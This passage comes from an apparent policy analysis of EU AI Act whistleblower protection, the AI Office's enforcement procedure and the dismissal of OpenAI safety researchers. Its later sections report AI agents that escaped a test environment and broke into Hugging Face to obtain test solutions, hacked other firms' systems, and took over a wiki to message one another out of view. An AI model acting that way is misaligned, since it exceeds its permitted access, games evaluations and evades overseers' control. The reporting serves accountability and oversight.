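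The question still matters for anyone who reported early. If an engineer wrote to the Office in March 2026 and the company dismissed them in October, the ban on retaliation applied by the time of the dismissal. But the Directive protects the engineer only if they reasonably believed, when reporting, that the information fell within its scope, and the Commission's warning makes that hard to show.

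### Who qualifies

The Directive protects people who learned about a breach through their work. They include everyone the Commission lists as a possible user of the tool, as well as trainees, volunteers and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and "facilitators", who help with the report in a work-related context. The Future of Life Institute points out that only individuals count as facilitators, not support organisations.

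A person who reports a breach is protected only if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true and that it fell within the scope of the Directive. If an engineer reports that the company skipped a required safety test, and the Office later finds that another team had run it, the engineer is still protected as long as the mistake was reasonable. The person's motives for reporting are irrelevant. Someone who knowingly reports false information can face penalties.

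The Directive protects people who report reasonable suspicions, even if the breach has not happened yet. An engineer can report that managers are about to release a model without assessing its risks, or that someone is trying to conceal a breach. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording.

### Internal, external and public reports

Employees can report to their company, to an authority or to both. Governments must encourage people to use the internal channel first where it can work and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but nobody is required to do so. An internal report may get a problem fixed within days, but it also reveals to the company who is worried.

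The Directive defines external reporting as reporting to a national authority, which would leave out the AI Office, but Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies "under the same conditions". Even so, in a guide published before August 2026, the Future of Life Institute and AIWI expected people to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to Brussels.

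One reason to prefer a national authority is that the Directive's detailed rules on handling reports bind national authorities but not the Commission. However, according to AIWI, the AI Office has voluntarily committed to the same confidentiality standards. Those standards protect the reporter's name and any other information that could reveal it "directly or indirectly", so a fact that only six people knew should be protected too. They allow disclosure where the law requires it for an investigation or a court case, including to protect the rights of the accused, but the authority must normally warn the reporter first.

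The Directive protects people who go public only in some situations. The first is when they have already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action by the deadline for giving feedback. An engineer who reported through the tool on 1 March 2027 might therefore be protected if they spoke to a newspaper in June. The Directive doesn't define "appropriate action", so the engineer would be taking a risk if the Office had replied that it was looking into the matter.

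An engineer can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The same applies if reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success. The AI Office's small staff may not be enough to meet that last condition, because the Directive's own examples are more extreme, such as an authority that colludes with the company.

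A private conversation with an outside researcher fits none of these routes. The researcher isn't an authority, and the conversation doesn't make the information public. It could count as an internal report only if the company had hired the researcher's organisation to run its reporting channel.

### What the protection consists of

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, poor references, harassment and damage to someone's reputation on social media, as well as threats and failed attempts to retaliate. It also covers blacklisting, which matters in an industry where a few companies employ most of the specialists.

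The rule on the burden of proof is probably the protection that helps employees most in court. An employee has to show only that they made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the company was retaliating, unless the company proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Without this rule, the employee would have to find evidence of the company's motives, and most of that evidence would be in the company's own emails.

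Anonymous reporters keep their protection if the company later identifies them, but they must still prove that they made the report. Their messages in the tool's inbox could prove this. The company may rebut the presumption that a dismissal was retaliation by showing that the managers who dismissed the employee did not know about any report. Anonymity therefore makes retaliation less likely but can make a later legal claim harder to win.

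People who report also aren't liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or revealing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer could probably attach the shelved test report, but would struggle to justify attaching the model's weights. Nor are they liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. They would normally be protected for opening a file on a shared drive, but not for hacking into a manager's account.

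The Directive doesn't override the rules on classified information or the confidentiality of legal advice, so an engineer who passes on a memo from the company's outside lawyers may lose immunity for disclosing it.

Under Article 24, no contract, company policy or private arbitration agreement can waive or limit these rights. Employees who suffer retaliation are entitled to full compensation, and courts can grant interim relief while a case is under way. Employees have to seek these remedies under national law. The AI Office can't order a company to give someone their job back.

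### Internal channels and the Code of Practice

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must keep the reporter's identity confidential, confirm receipt of the report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow up, and give feedback within three months. They must also explain how to report to national authorities and, "where relevant", to EU bodies. A model provider with such a channel should therefore tell its staff about the AI Office's reporting tool.

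The threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American developer with 5,000 employees and a 30-person subsidiary in Dublin may not need a channel there. Its Dublin staff would still have protection if they reported to an authority.

Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter also covers whistleblowing. Under it, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One example it gives is that the company tells staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website. Another is that the company doesn't retaliate in any form, including through legal action or negative evaluations, against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

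These examples are weaker than ordinary commitments. They are joined by "and/or", so a signatory could argue that it has a healthy risk culture without following all of them. A March 2025 draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment. The Code also gives employees no right to sue.

The Code goes further than the Directive in other ways. It covers information about systemic risks even if no one has broken a rule, and it doesn't limit the promise to staff in the EU. If a signatory dismissed a researcher in California for writing to the AI Office, the Office could ask the company how the dismissal fits with the measure. It would have less basis for asking Meta, which hasn't signed the Code.

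### Where the protection is weak

#### National differences

Every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, some very late. In March 2025, the Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' laws, including in which breaches they cover and how they protect people against retaliation. Its guide also noted that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not yet designated an authority to receive reports about AI.

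Remedies also differ between member states. Irish law, for example, caps compensation for unfairly dismissed whistleblowers at 260 weeks' pay. Two engineers who send the Office the same report, one from Dublin and one from Paris, could therefore get quite different protection.

#### Staff outside the EU

The Directive doesn't specify its geographic scope. The Future of Life Institute reads it as covering employees of any citizenship who work in the EU, even under a foreign contract, or who work elsewhere under a contract governed by EU law. On this reading, the Directive excludes most safety researchers at the leading American companies, who work in California under American contracts.

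London is also outside the EU, so a researcher at Google DeepMind there would have to rely on British law, which makes it easier to claim protection for reports to specified British regulators than for reports to anyone else.

AIWI suggests that some Americans could qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. This requires a separate procedure, and many safety problems are unrelated to what shareholders were told.

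#### Shares and secrecy agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which gives the companies leverage over former employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

Article 24 should make such a clause unenforceable against someone who reports a breach under the Directive. But a Dublin employee may hold shares in the American parent under a plan governed by Delaware law, and would then have to persuade an American court to apply EU law or find an EU court willing to hear the claim. A company can also act less openly, for example by leaving a former employee out of the next sale of private shares. That would count as retaliation if the report prompted it, and the reversed burden of proof would help the employee,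 who might nevertheless never hear about the sale.

#### Risks that break no rule

The tool invites information about "any other activities" that could endanger the public, but the Directive protects only reports about breaches. An engineer who reports such activities may therefore have less protection than they expect. The allowance for reasonable mistakes doesn't help someone who knows the conduct is legal and reports it because it is dangerous.

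The Future of Life Institute considers it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only when a company uses a model internally without releasing it. Some of the most serious concerns at AI companies are about such risks. The engineer would do best to explain which duty the company may have broken, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as well as describe the danger.

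#### No rewards

The AI Office doesn't pay for information, unlike the SEC, which gives whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. The Directive entitles employees to compensation for their losses, but they may have to wait years for it, and someone who earns $1 million a year could lose a lot of income in the meantime.

### California's SB 53 and the proposed federal law

California's law for AI whistleblowers, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It bans these developers from retaliating against certain employees and from using contracts or policies to stop those employees from reporting.

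SB 53 protects far fewer people than the Directive. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a worrying test result wouldn't qualify, and neither would a contractor. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

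SB 53's protection is broader than EU law in one respect, because the danger reported doesn't have to involve a breach of any rule. The law also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Successful claimants could get their jobs back and receive double back pay. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law by then.

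| | Whistleblower Directive | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Anyone who learned of a breach through work | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Employees and contractors |
| Dangers that break no rule | Generally no | Yes, if catastrophic | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Link between report and retaliation | Court presumes it | Employee must show the report contributed | Employee must show the report contributed |
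| Status | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not law |

SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who have the power to act, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators. California's general whistleblower law covers only breaches of federal, state and local rules. A safety researcher in San Francisco who reports a breach of EU law to the AI Office may therefore have no protection in either the US or the EU.

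### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

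OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details.

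The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his work. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping AI models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

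OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported the mistake within minutes.

Besides the researchers' contact with METR, their contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, was in dispute. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with him (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Twenty Democratic members of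 the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared and why it was a reason to fire them.

#### If they had worked in Dublin

If the three had worked for OpenAI in Dublin, the Directive would probably not have protected their contacts with METR and Greenblatt, because neither is an authority and a private chat isn't a public disclosure. Korbak could have argued under ordinary employment law that he was doing his job, but he wouldn't have had the Directive's reversed burden of proof.

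If they had instead written to the AI Office in September 2026, they would have qualified as employees, and Article 6(4) would have covered the channel. Protection would also have depended on what they reported. According to the letter from the House Democrats, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Such a report could reasonably allege a breach of the duty to mitigate systemic risks, although OpenAI might reply that the Act doesn't cover models it was still testing internally.

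Balesni's concern would have been harder to present as a breach of the AI Act. He and his colleagues feared that new models were becoming more difficult to monitor, but no article of the Act prohibits a company from building a model that is hard to monitor. They would have had to explain why losing the ability to monitor its models meant that OpenAI was no longer controlling a systemic risk.

If the report qualified, the dismissed employees could have included any details of a model's design that the Office needed to understand the breach, and OpenAI couldn't have used a confidentiality agreement to punish them for it. A court would have presumed that the dismissals were retaliation. To rebut this, OpenAI would have had to produce the policies, the messages and the reasons for each decision, because its public statement about a "breach of trust" would not have been enough.

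OpenAI might still have won. If the three had written to the Office and also sent Greenblatt confidential designs, OpenAI could have argued that it fired them for the disclosure to Greenblatt, which the Directive doesn't cover. In Wang's case, the court would have had to decide whether the email was the real reason or a pretext. If her report had drawn on that email, the Directive would have shielded her from liability for obtaining it unless opening it was a crime, which seems unlikely on her account.

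They would have had much less protection if they had written to the AI Office from the United States, because the Directive probably wouldn't apply and SB 53 doesn't cover reports to the Office. SB 53 could have protected them if they had sent the same letter to California's Attorney General, because their work included assessing catastrophic risks. They would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial or that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI has signed the whole Code of Practice, so the AI Office could have asked the company to explain the dismissals, but the Office couldn't have reversed them.

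## How a tip becomes evidence

A whistleblower's report rarely proves a breach by itself. The Commission has to prove its case, and an anonymous message about a hidden test result is one person's account, which the company can deny. The sender may not know that another team repeated the test, and a screenshot could be fake.

A tip mainly helps officials decide where to use their formal powers. If it names a document, the Office can demand that document. If it describes how the model gave dangerous answers, evaluators know what to test. A tip can also lead officials to doubt an explanation they would otherwise have accepted, such as a company's statement that a test failed for technical reasons.

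The Office can request information from a model provider without suspecting a breach. To open a formal investigation into an AI system, it needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, and a detailed report from an insider could provide those grounds.

### Other leads

| Lead | Who sends it | What it requires | Deadline for the Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower report | Insider | A suspicion | Three months for feedback, normally |
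| Serious incident report | Provider | An incident | None |
| Qualified alert | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria | Two weeks to decide |
| Downstream complaint | Company that builds on the model | Reasons for alleging a breach | None |
| Request about an AI system | National authority | Well-founded reasons to suspect a breach | Four months |
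| Request about a model | National authority | A need connected with its own work | None |

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the Office. Signatories of the Code of Practice have between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The European Parliament and Council also chose the Office to receive incident reports about the high-risk systems it supervises, but this will matter little until the main rules for such systems start to apply in December 2027.

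The company writes its incident reports itself, and only after something has gone wrong. If it hides a bad test result, it may have no incident to report until somebody misuses the model. An insider can also reveal that an incident report is incomplete. For example, a company might report that a thief used a stolen password to copy part of a model, but leave out that its engineers had warned about the weakness a month earlier.

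A qualified alert carries more weight than a tip because at least 31 of the scientific panel's 60 experts must support it. *Article 90* requires the panel to give the facts and reasons behind an alert, and lets it include information it gathered on its own initiative. The European Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to.

The panel's weakness is that it sees companies mostly from outside. An engineer who writes directly to one of its members takes a risk, because an individual adviser may not count as an authority under the Whistleblower Directive.

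Downstream complaints can come closer to proving a breach. Under Article 89, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the complainant must describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks the model provider infringed them. A travel company that never received the documentation for the model it uses can attach its emails requesting it. But the company is unlikely to know about a test that the developer hid.

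National authorities can ask the Office to look into an AI system if they have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. The Office must tell them within four months whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must keep the authority informed of major developments. The request must go through the country's official contact point, which many member states were late in designating.

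The four-month deadline doesn't apply to models. *Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work, but it sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. If an engineer reports a hidden model test to a national authority instead of the Office, the case could therefore wait indefinitely for the Commission to respond.

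### An example: the missing test

The San Francisco engineer who used the Whistleblower Tool on 1 March 2027 works for a company that has signed the Code of Practice. The company released its model in February and sent the Office a Model Report, in which signatories explain how they assessed a model's systemic risks and why they consider them acceptable. The report lists eleven tests for biological risks, but the engineer writes that the company ran a twelfth in January, in which the model gave people without scientific training useful help in planning a biological attack.

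#### 1. Triage

Officials first check whether the engineer's account could describe a breach. Leaving a test out of the Model Report doesn't automatically breach the Act, because the Code is voluntary. But the Act requires the company to include its evaluation results in its technical documentation and, under Article 55, to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

A specialist compares the engineer's account with the Model Report, which doesn't mention the test. Officials send follow-up questions through the tool's inbox, and the engineer replies that six people saw the results.

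Many cases would end here. The report may be too vague, the engineer may stop logging in, or the safety unit may have more urgent work. If the company hasn't signed the Code, officials may have no Model Report to compare with the engineer's account.

#### 2. The information request

Asking only for the missing test would expose the engineer, so officials should ask for a list of every test for biological, chemical and cyber risks since training began, including abandoned and repeated ones, with dates, model versions and results. They could also ask for all drafts of the Model Report, which might show who removed the test and when.

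The Office could hide the source even better by sending the same questions to several companies. Its first requests went to more than one developer, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A request must state its purpose, but officials can truthfully say they are checking whether Model Reports are complete.

The formal request also strengthens the legal case. The company sent its Model Report under a voluntary code, so the fine for misleading answers to information requests may not cover omissions from that report. But if the company leaves the test off the list that the Commission has formally demanded, it risks a fine for that omission alone.

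The company could delete records before it replies. The Office can order providers of AI systems to retain data and documents, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power over model providers. The company could also argue in court that the request is broader than necessary.

#### 3. Checking the answer

If the company lists the test and hands over the results, the Office has evidence from the company itself and no longer needs to rely on the engineer's word. This is also the safest outcome for the engineer.

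If the company leaves the test out, officials have good reason to believe its answer is false, but they can't confront the company with the engineer's account without revealing that there was a source. They need other evidence of the test, so they could ask for records of the computing jobs that used the model in January, or for invoices from outside biologists who helped with testing.

The company might instead admit that it ran the test but say that a software fault made the results worthless. Officials can ask the engineer whether there was a fault and who found it. If the team repaired the fault, repeated the test and reported the new result, the case should end. It will probably also end if officials find nothing to support the engineer's account.

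#### 4. The model evaluation

If the documents don't answer the question, the Office can test the model after consulting the AI Board. It should avoid mentioning the engineer to the Board, because representatives of all 27 member states sit on it and a detail could easily leak.

The engineer's description could save the evaluators weeks, because they would know which tasks to set and which tools to give the participants. They should test the January version as well as the current one. If the company has updated the model and kept no copy of the January version, a harmless result from the current version would prove very little about the earlier one.

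If the evaluators get the same alarming result as the engineer's team, the company can hardly blame a software fault. But the Office still needs internal documents to show what the managers knew in January.

#### 5. Preliminary findings

The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. By this stage, the Commission should be able to support its case without relying on the engineer, using the list of tests, the drafts, the January results and its own evaluation.

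The company will probably reply that its researchers disagreed in good faith about whether the test was reliable. A comment in a draft such as "take this out before it goes to Brussels" would be strong evidence against this claim. Without such evidence, the Commission may be unable to prove intent or negligence.

If the engineer's messages are the only evidence that managers knew about the result, the Commission must choose between citing them, which could expose the engineer, and dropping that part of the case.

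#### 6. The decision

The Commission can now fine the company or close the case. It could also accept a binding commitment from the company, for example to report every dangerous-capability test. A trade dispute with Washington could delay the decision.

If the Commission opened proceedings in early 2028 and took about two years to reach a decision, as it did in its first case against X, it would impose the fine in early 2030, almost three years after the engineer's report. The company could then ask the EU courts to annul the decision, and might argue that the Commission had withheld part of the evidence from it.

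### What competition cases teach about informants

The Commission has made serious mistakes in both directions, by exposing an informant and by hiding one from the accused company.

In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly told the Commission about the company's anti-competitive vitamin contracts. During the investigation, officials gave Roche staff copies of documents he had supplied, and the company used them to identify him. Swiss police arrested him at the border on New Year's Eve 1974, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody.

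In *Adams* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable because it had learned that Roche might have the Commission's informant, Adams, prosecuted and had not warned him. The Court awarded him only half the damages, partly because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him. An engineer who uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool should therefore point out in writing any risk that the documents they submit could identify them.

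The Commission kept too much hidden in its case against the American chipmaker Qualcomm, which it fined €997 million in 2018. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022. Before the formal proceedings began, officials had met an informant who gave them incriminating evidence and wanted to stay anonymous. According to the competition law blog Chilling Competition (2022), they made no record of the meeting, and Qualcomm learned of it only after the General Court asked about it during the litigation.

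The meeting with the informant was one of several procedural failures. According to the law firm Stibbe's *Take note(s)*, the court considered these failures sufficient to annul the decision even without the errors in the Commission's economic analysis. The Commission must record the "precise content" of interviews, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. It did not help the Commission that its decision used nothing from the badly recorded meetings with third parties, as National Law Review pointed out.

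The General Court still treated conversations before the formal start of an investigation somewhat differently, though it required a written document about the informant's evidence. In *Les Mousquetaires* (2023), the Court of Justice annulled decisions to inspect French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded earlier interviews with their suppliers. The AI Office would be wise to keep a record from the first contact. The tool's inbox does this automatically, but staff would have to record phone calls to whistleblowers themselves.

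A record of what an informant said need not name them. In *Dalmine* (2007), a case about a steel tube cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could use a document without revealing who had supplied it. The evidence must be reliable, and an unknown origin can make it less so, which is another reason to look for confirmation in the company's own records.

### Who may read the file

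Under the Procedural Regulation, the European Commission gives the accused company every document that the preliminary findings mention, after removing business secrets and other confidential information. The company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all documents on the file without redactions.

The company must name these advisers in advance, and they can't be its employees. They may not pass on what they read, and the Commission can require them to read the documents on its premises. The regulation doesn't forbid an adviser from taking a job with the company, but one who does so during the investigation or within three years of its end must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

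A lawyer paid by the company could therefore read the engineer's messages. Even if the lawyer repeats nothing, they have to question the company's staff to prepare the defence, and a manager could get clues from those questions about who sent the messages.

#### Consent that nobody gave

The regulation also presumes that people who voluntarily supply documents for the proceedings "agree" to this access. That may be reasonable for a rival company that sends in market data, but it is harsh on a frightened engineer. It is also hard to reconcile with the Office's commitment, which AIWI described, to obtain a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information. Presumed consent is not the "explicit consent" that Article 16 of the Whistleblower Directive requires before an authority reveals a whistleblower's identity to anyone beyond the staff who handle the report.

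The engineer has two good arguments. First, the presumption covers documents that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has already opened, and the engineer's report arrived long before then. Second, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches, and an implementing regulation can't override the Act.

The Commission could reply that Article 16 is addressed to member states, and that outside advisers may see "all documents on its file", regardless of when the Commission received them. It could also cite the Directive's exception for disclosures that the law requires to protect the rights of the accused, but that exception refers to court proceedings and investigations by national authorities, and the Commission isn't one. The EU courts do not appear to have decided how the two sets of rules apply together.

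#### The exception for harm

Article 8(4) offers the engineer the best protection. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold all or part of a document, even from outside advisers, if the likely harm to the person who submitted it outweighs its importance for the defence. An engineer in California who could lose their job, and probably has no legal protection against dismissal, has a strong claim to this treatment.

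The exception is easier to use if the Commission has built its case on other evidence, because the company then has less need to see the tip. It is harder to use if the engineer's messages contain something that helps the company, such as a remark that two colleagues considered the test badly designed.

In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice held that a company denied access to a document in its favour only has to show that the document could have been useful to its defence. The Commission would therefore have to find a way to disclose the colleagues' doubts. It could write a summary that doesn't reveal the source, or obtain the same information from the company's own emails.

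#### What counts as confidential

Article 8(5) excludes from the file "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission and other authorities. This probably covers only material that belongs to the authorities themselves. If it covered all confidential information, including the engineer's name, outside advisers would have little right to see unredacted documents. An official's internal note about the tip should therefore be excluded, but the engineer's original message probably wouldn't be. The Commission may disclose even protected information if it needs it to prove an infringement.

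For AI systems, the European Parliament and Council provided for "negotiated disclosure" of the file, which must protect the business secrets of the company and others. The provision doesn't mention informants' identities. The Commission can still add details in the separate rules for systems, and it should use them to protect whistleblowers explicitly.

Whatever the legal answer, officials can take steps to protect the engineer's identity. They can store the engineer's name apart from the case file, or never ask for it. They can also ask the engineer early on to mark every passage that could identify them and to supply a version without those passages. If the engineer misses a deadline for doing so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, but it need not. It shouldn't do so when the sender is anonymous, because they may have lost the passcode.

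Above all, the Office should write to the engineer before it sends the company its preliminary findings. Once the company receives them, it can ask to see the file, and the engineer may need time to find a lawyer or another job.

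## The first information requests and the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had broken into other organisations' computers. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a model evaluation, formal proceedings or a fine in any of these cases.

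### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent the requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The public learned of them two days later. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The requests can't have been sent on 29 August, the date some accounts give, because Virkkunen had already discussed them by then. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published on 1 September, appears to describe the same requests, not a second round.

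A Commission spokesman said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). One strand of the requests covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Euractiv counted more than 30 companies for the copyright strand alone, while Borak's figure covers both. The two counts are compatible if the safety questions went to a smaller group that also received the copyright questions. Mätzler's account supports this, since it describes additional questions to providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55.

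The Office wrote to only some providers. It sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office already had a close dialogue with some providers.

Virkkunen described three subjects in the safety strand:

- how companies protect their models and the hardware they run on, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
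- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

On 9 October she added that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients about whether they had to reply. In EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple request" unanswered, and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading answer. It has to answer if the Commission makes the request by formal decision. These letters were based on Article 91 of the AI Act, which has no voluntary kind of request, so recipients had to answer.

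Euractiv reported that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine. Article 101 would allow a fine after the first request, so in practice the Commission may still give companies a second chance. It has not published any replies or said how many companies answered.

### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment with limited internet access, but DW, citing OpenAI's account, reported that they used a large amount of computing power to find a way out. They then broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions to the test.

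Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Whether those models had been released matters for the legal dispute. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally. But another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, according to Digital SME, an association of small technology companies.

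Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies, also during cybersecurity tests.

Two more OpenAI cases became public in September. In one, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts on it, mostly to pass messages to one another. In the other, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software, in May. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not sent it an incident report about RubyGems.

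Reports of the Commission's inquiry name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test.

### From voluntary answers to formal questions

At the end of July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before they became public. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so in OpenAI's case this can only mean before OpenAI's role became public. According to Euronext, the officials were waiting for more information and would consider whether to follow up "more formally".

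On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier refused to say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents without undue delay. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September.

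It is also unclear which deadline applied. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents are not known to have stolen anything from the wiki or caused measurable harm, so OpenAI could argue that neither deadline applied. If the Commission accepted that argument, companies would have no fixed deadline for reporting agents that escape their control but do no obvious damage.

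On 11 September, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. He replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was listing the Commission's existing powers, though, and didn't threaten to recall any particular model. The Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

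By then the cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing does not appear to be a formal evaluation under Article 92.

The Commission resisted suggestions that it needed new rules. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

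In mid-September, the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. They must therefore have received the requests between 24 August and 9 October, but the Commission has not given the exact date.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the information requests as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. It had therefore tried dialogue first, as the Commission had promised. Virkkunen confirmed the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October but did not name the recipients.

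The latest known step came in November, when the Commission asked both companies for additional information. According to Uuk, who cited the news site Rapporteur, the questions covered:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

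The last question goes beyond the incidents. Balesni and the other researchers OpenAI dismissed had publicly raised the same concern in October, but the Commission has not said which reports it meant. Building a model that is hard to monitor isn't a breach in itself, but the Office can ask how the company controls the risks.

Uuk also reported that the open letter from Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

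### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

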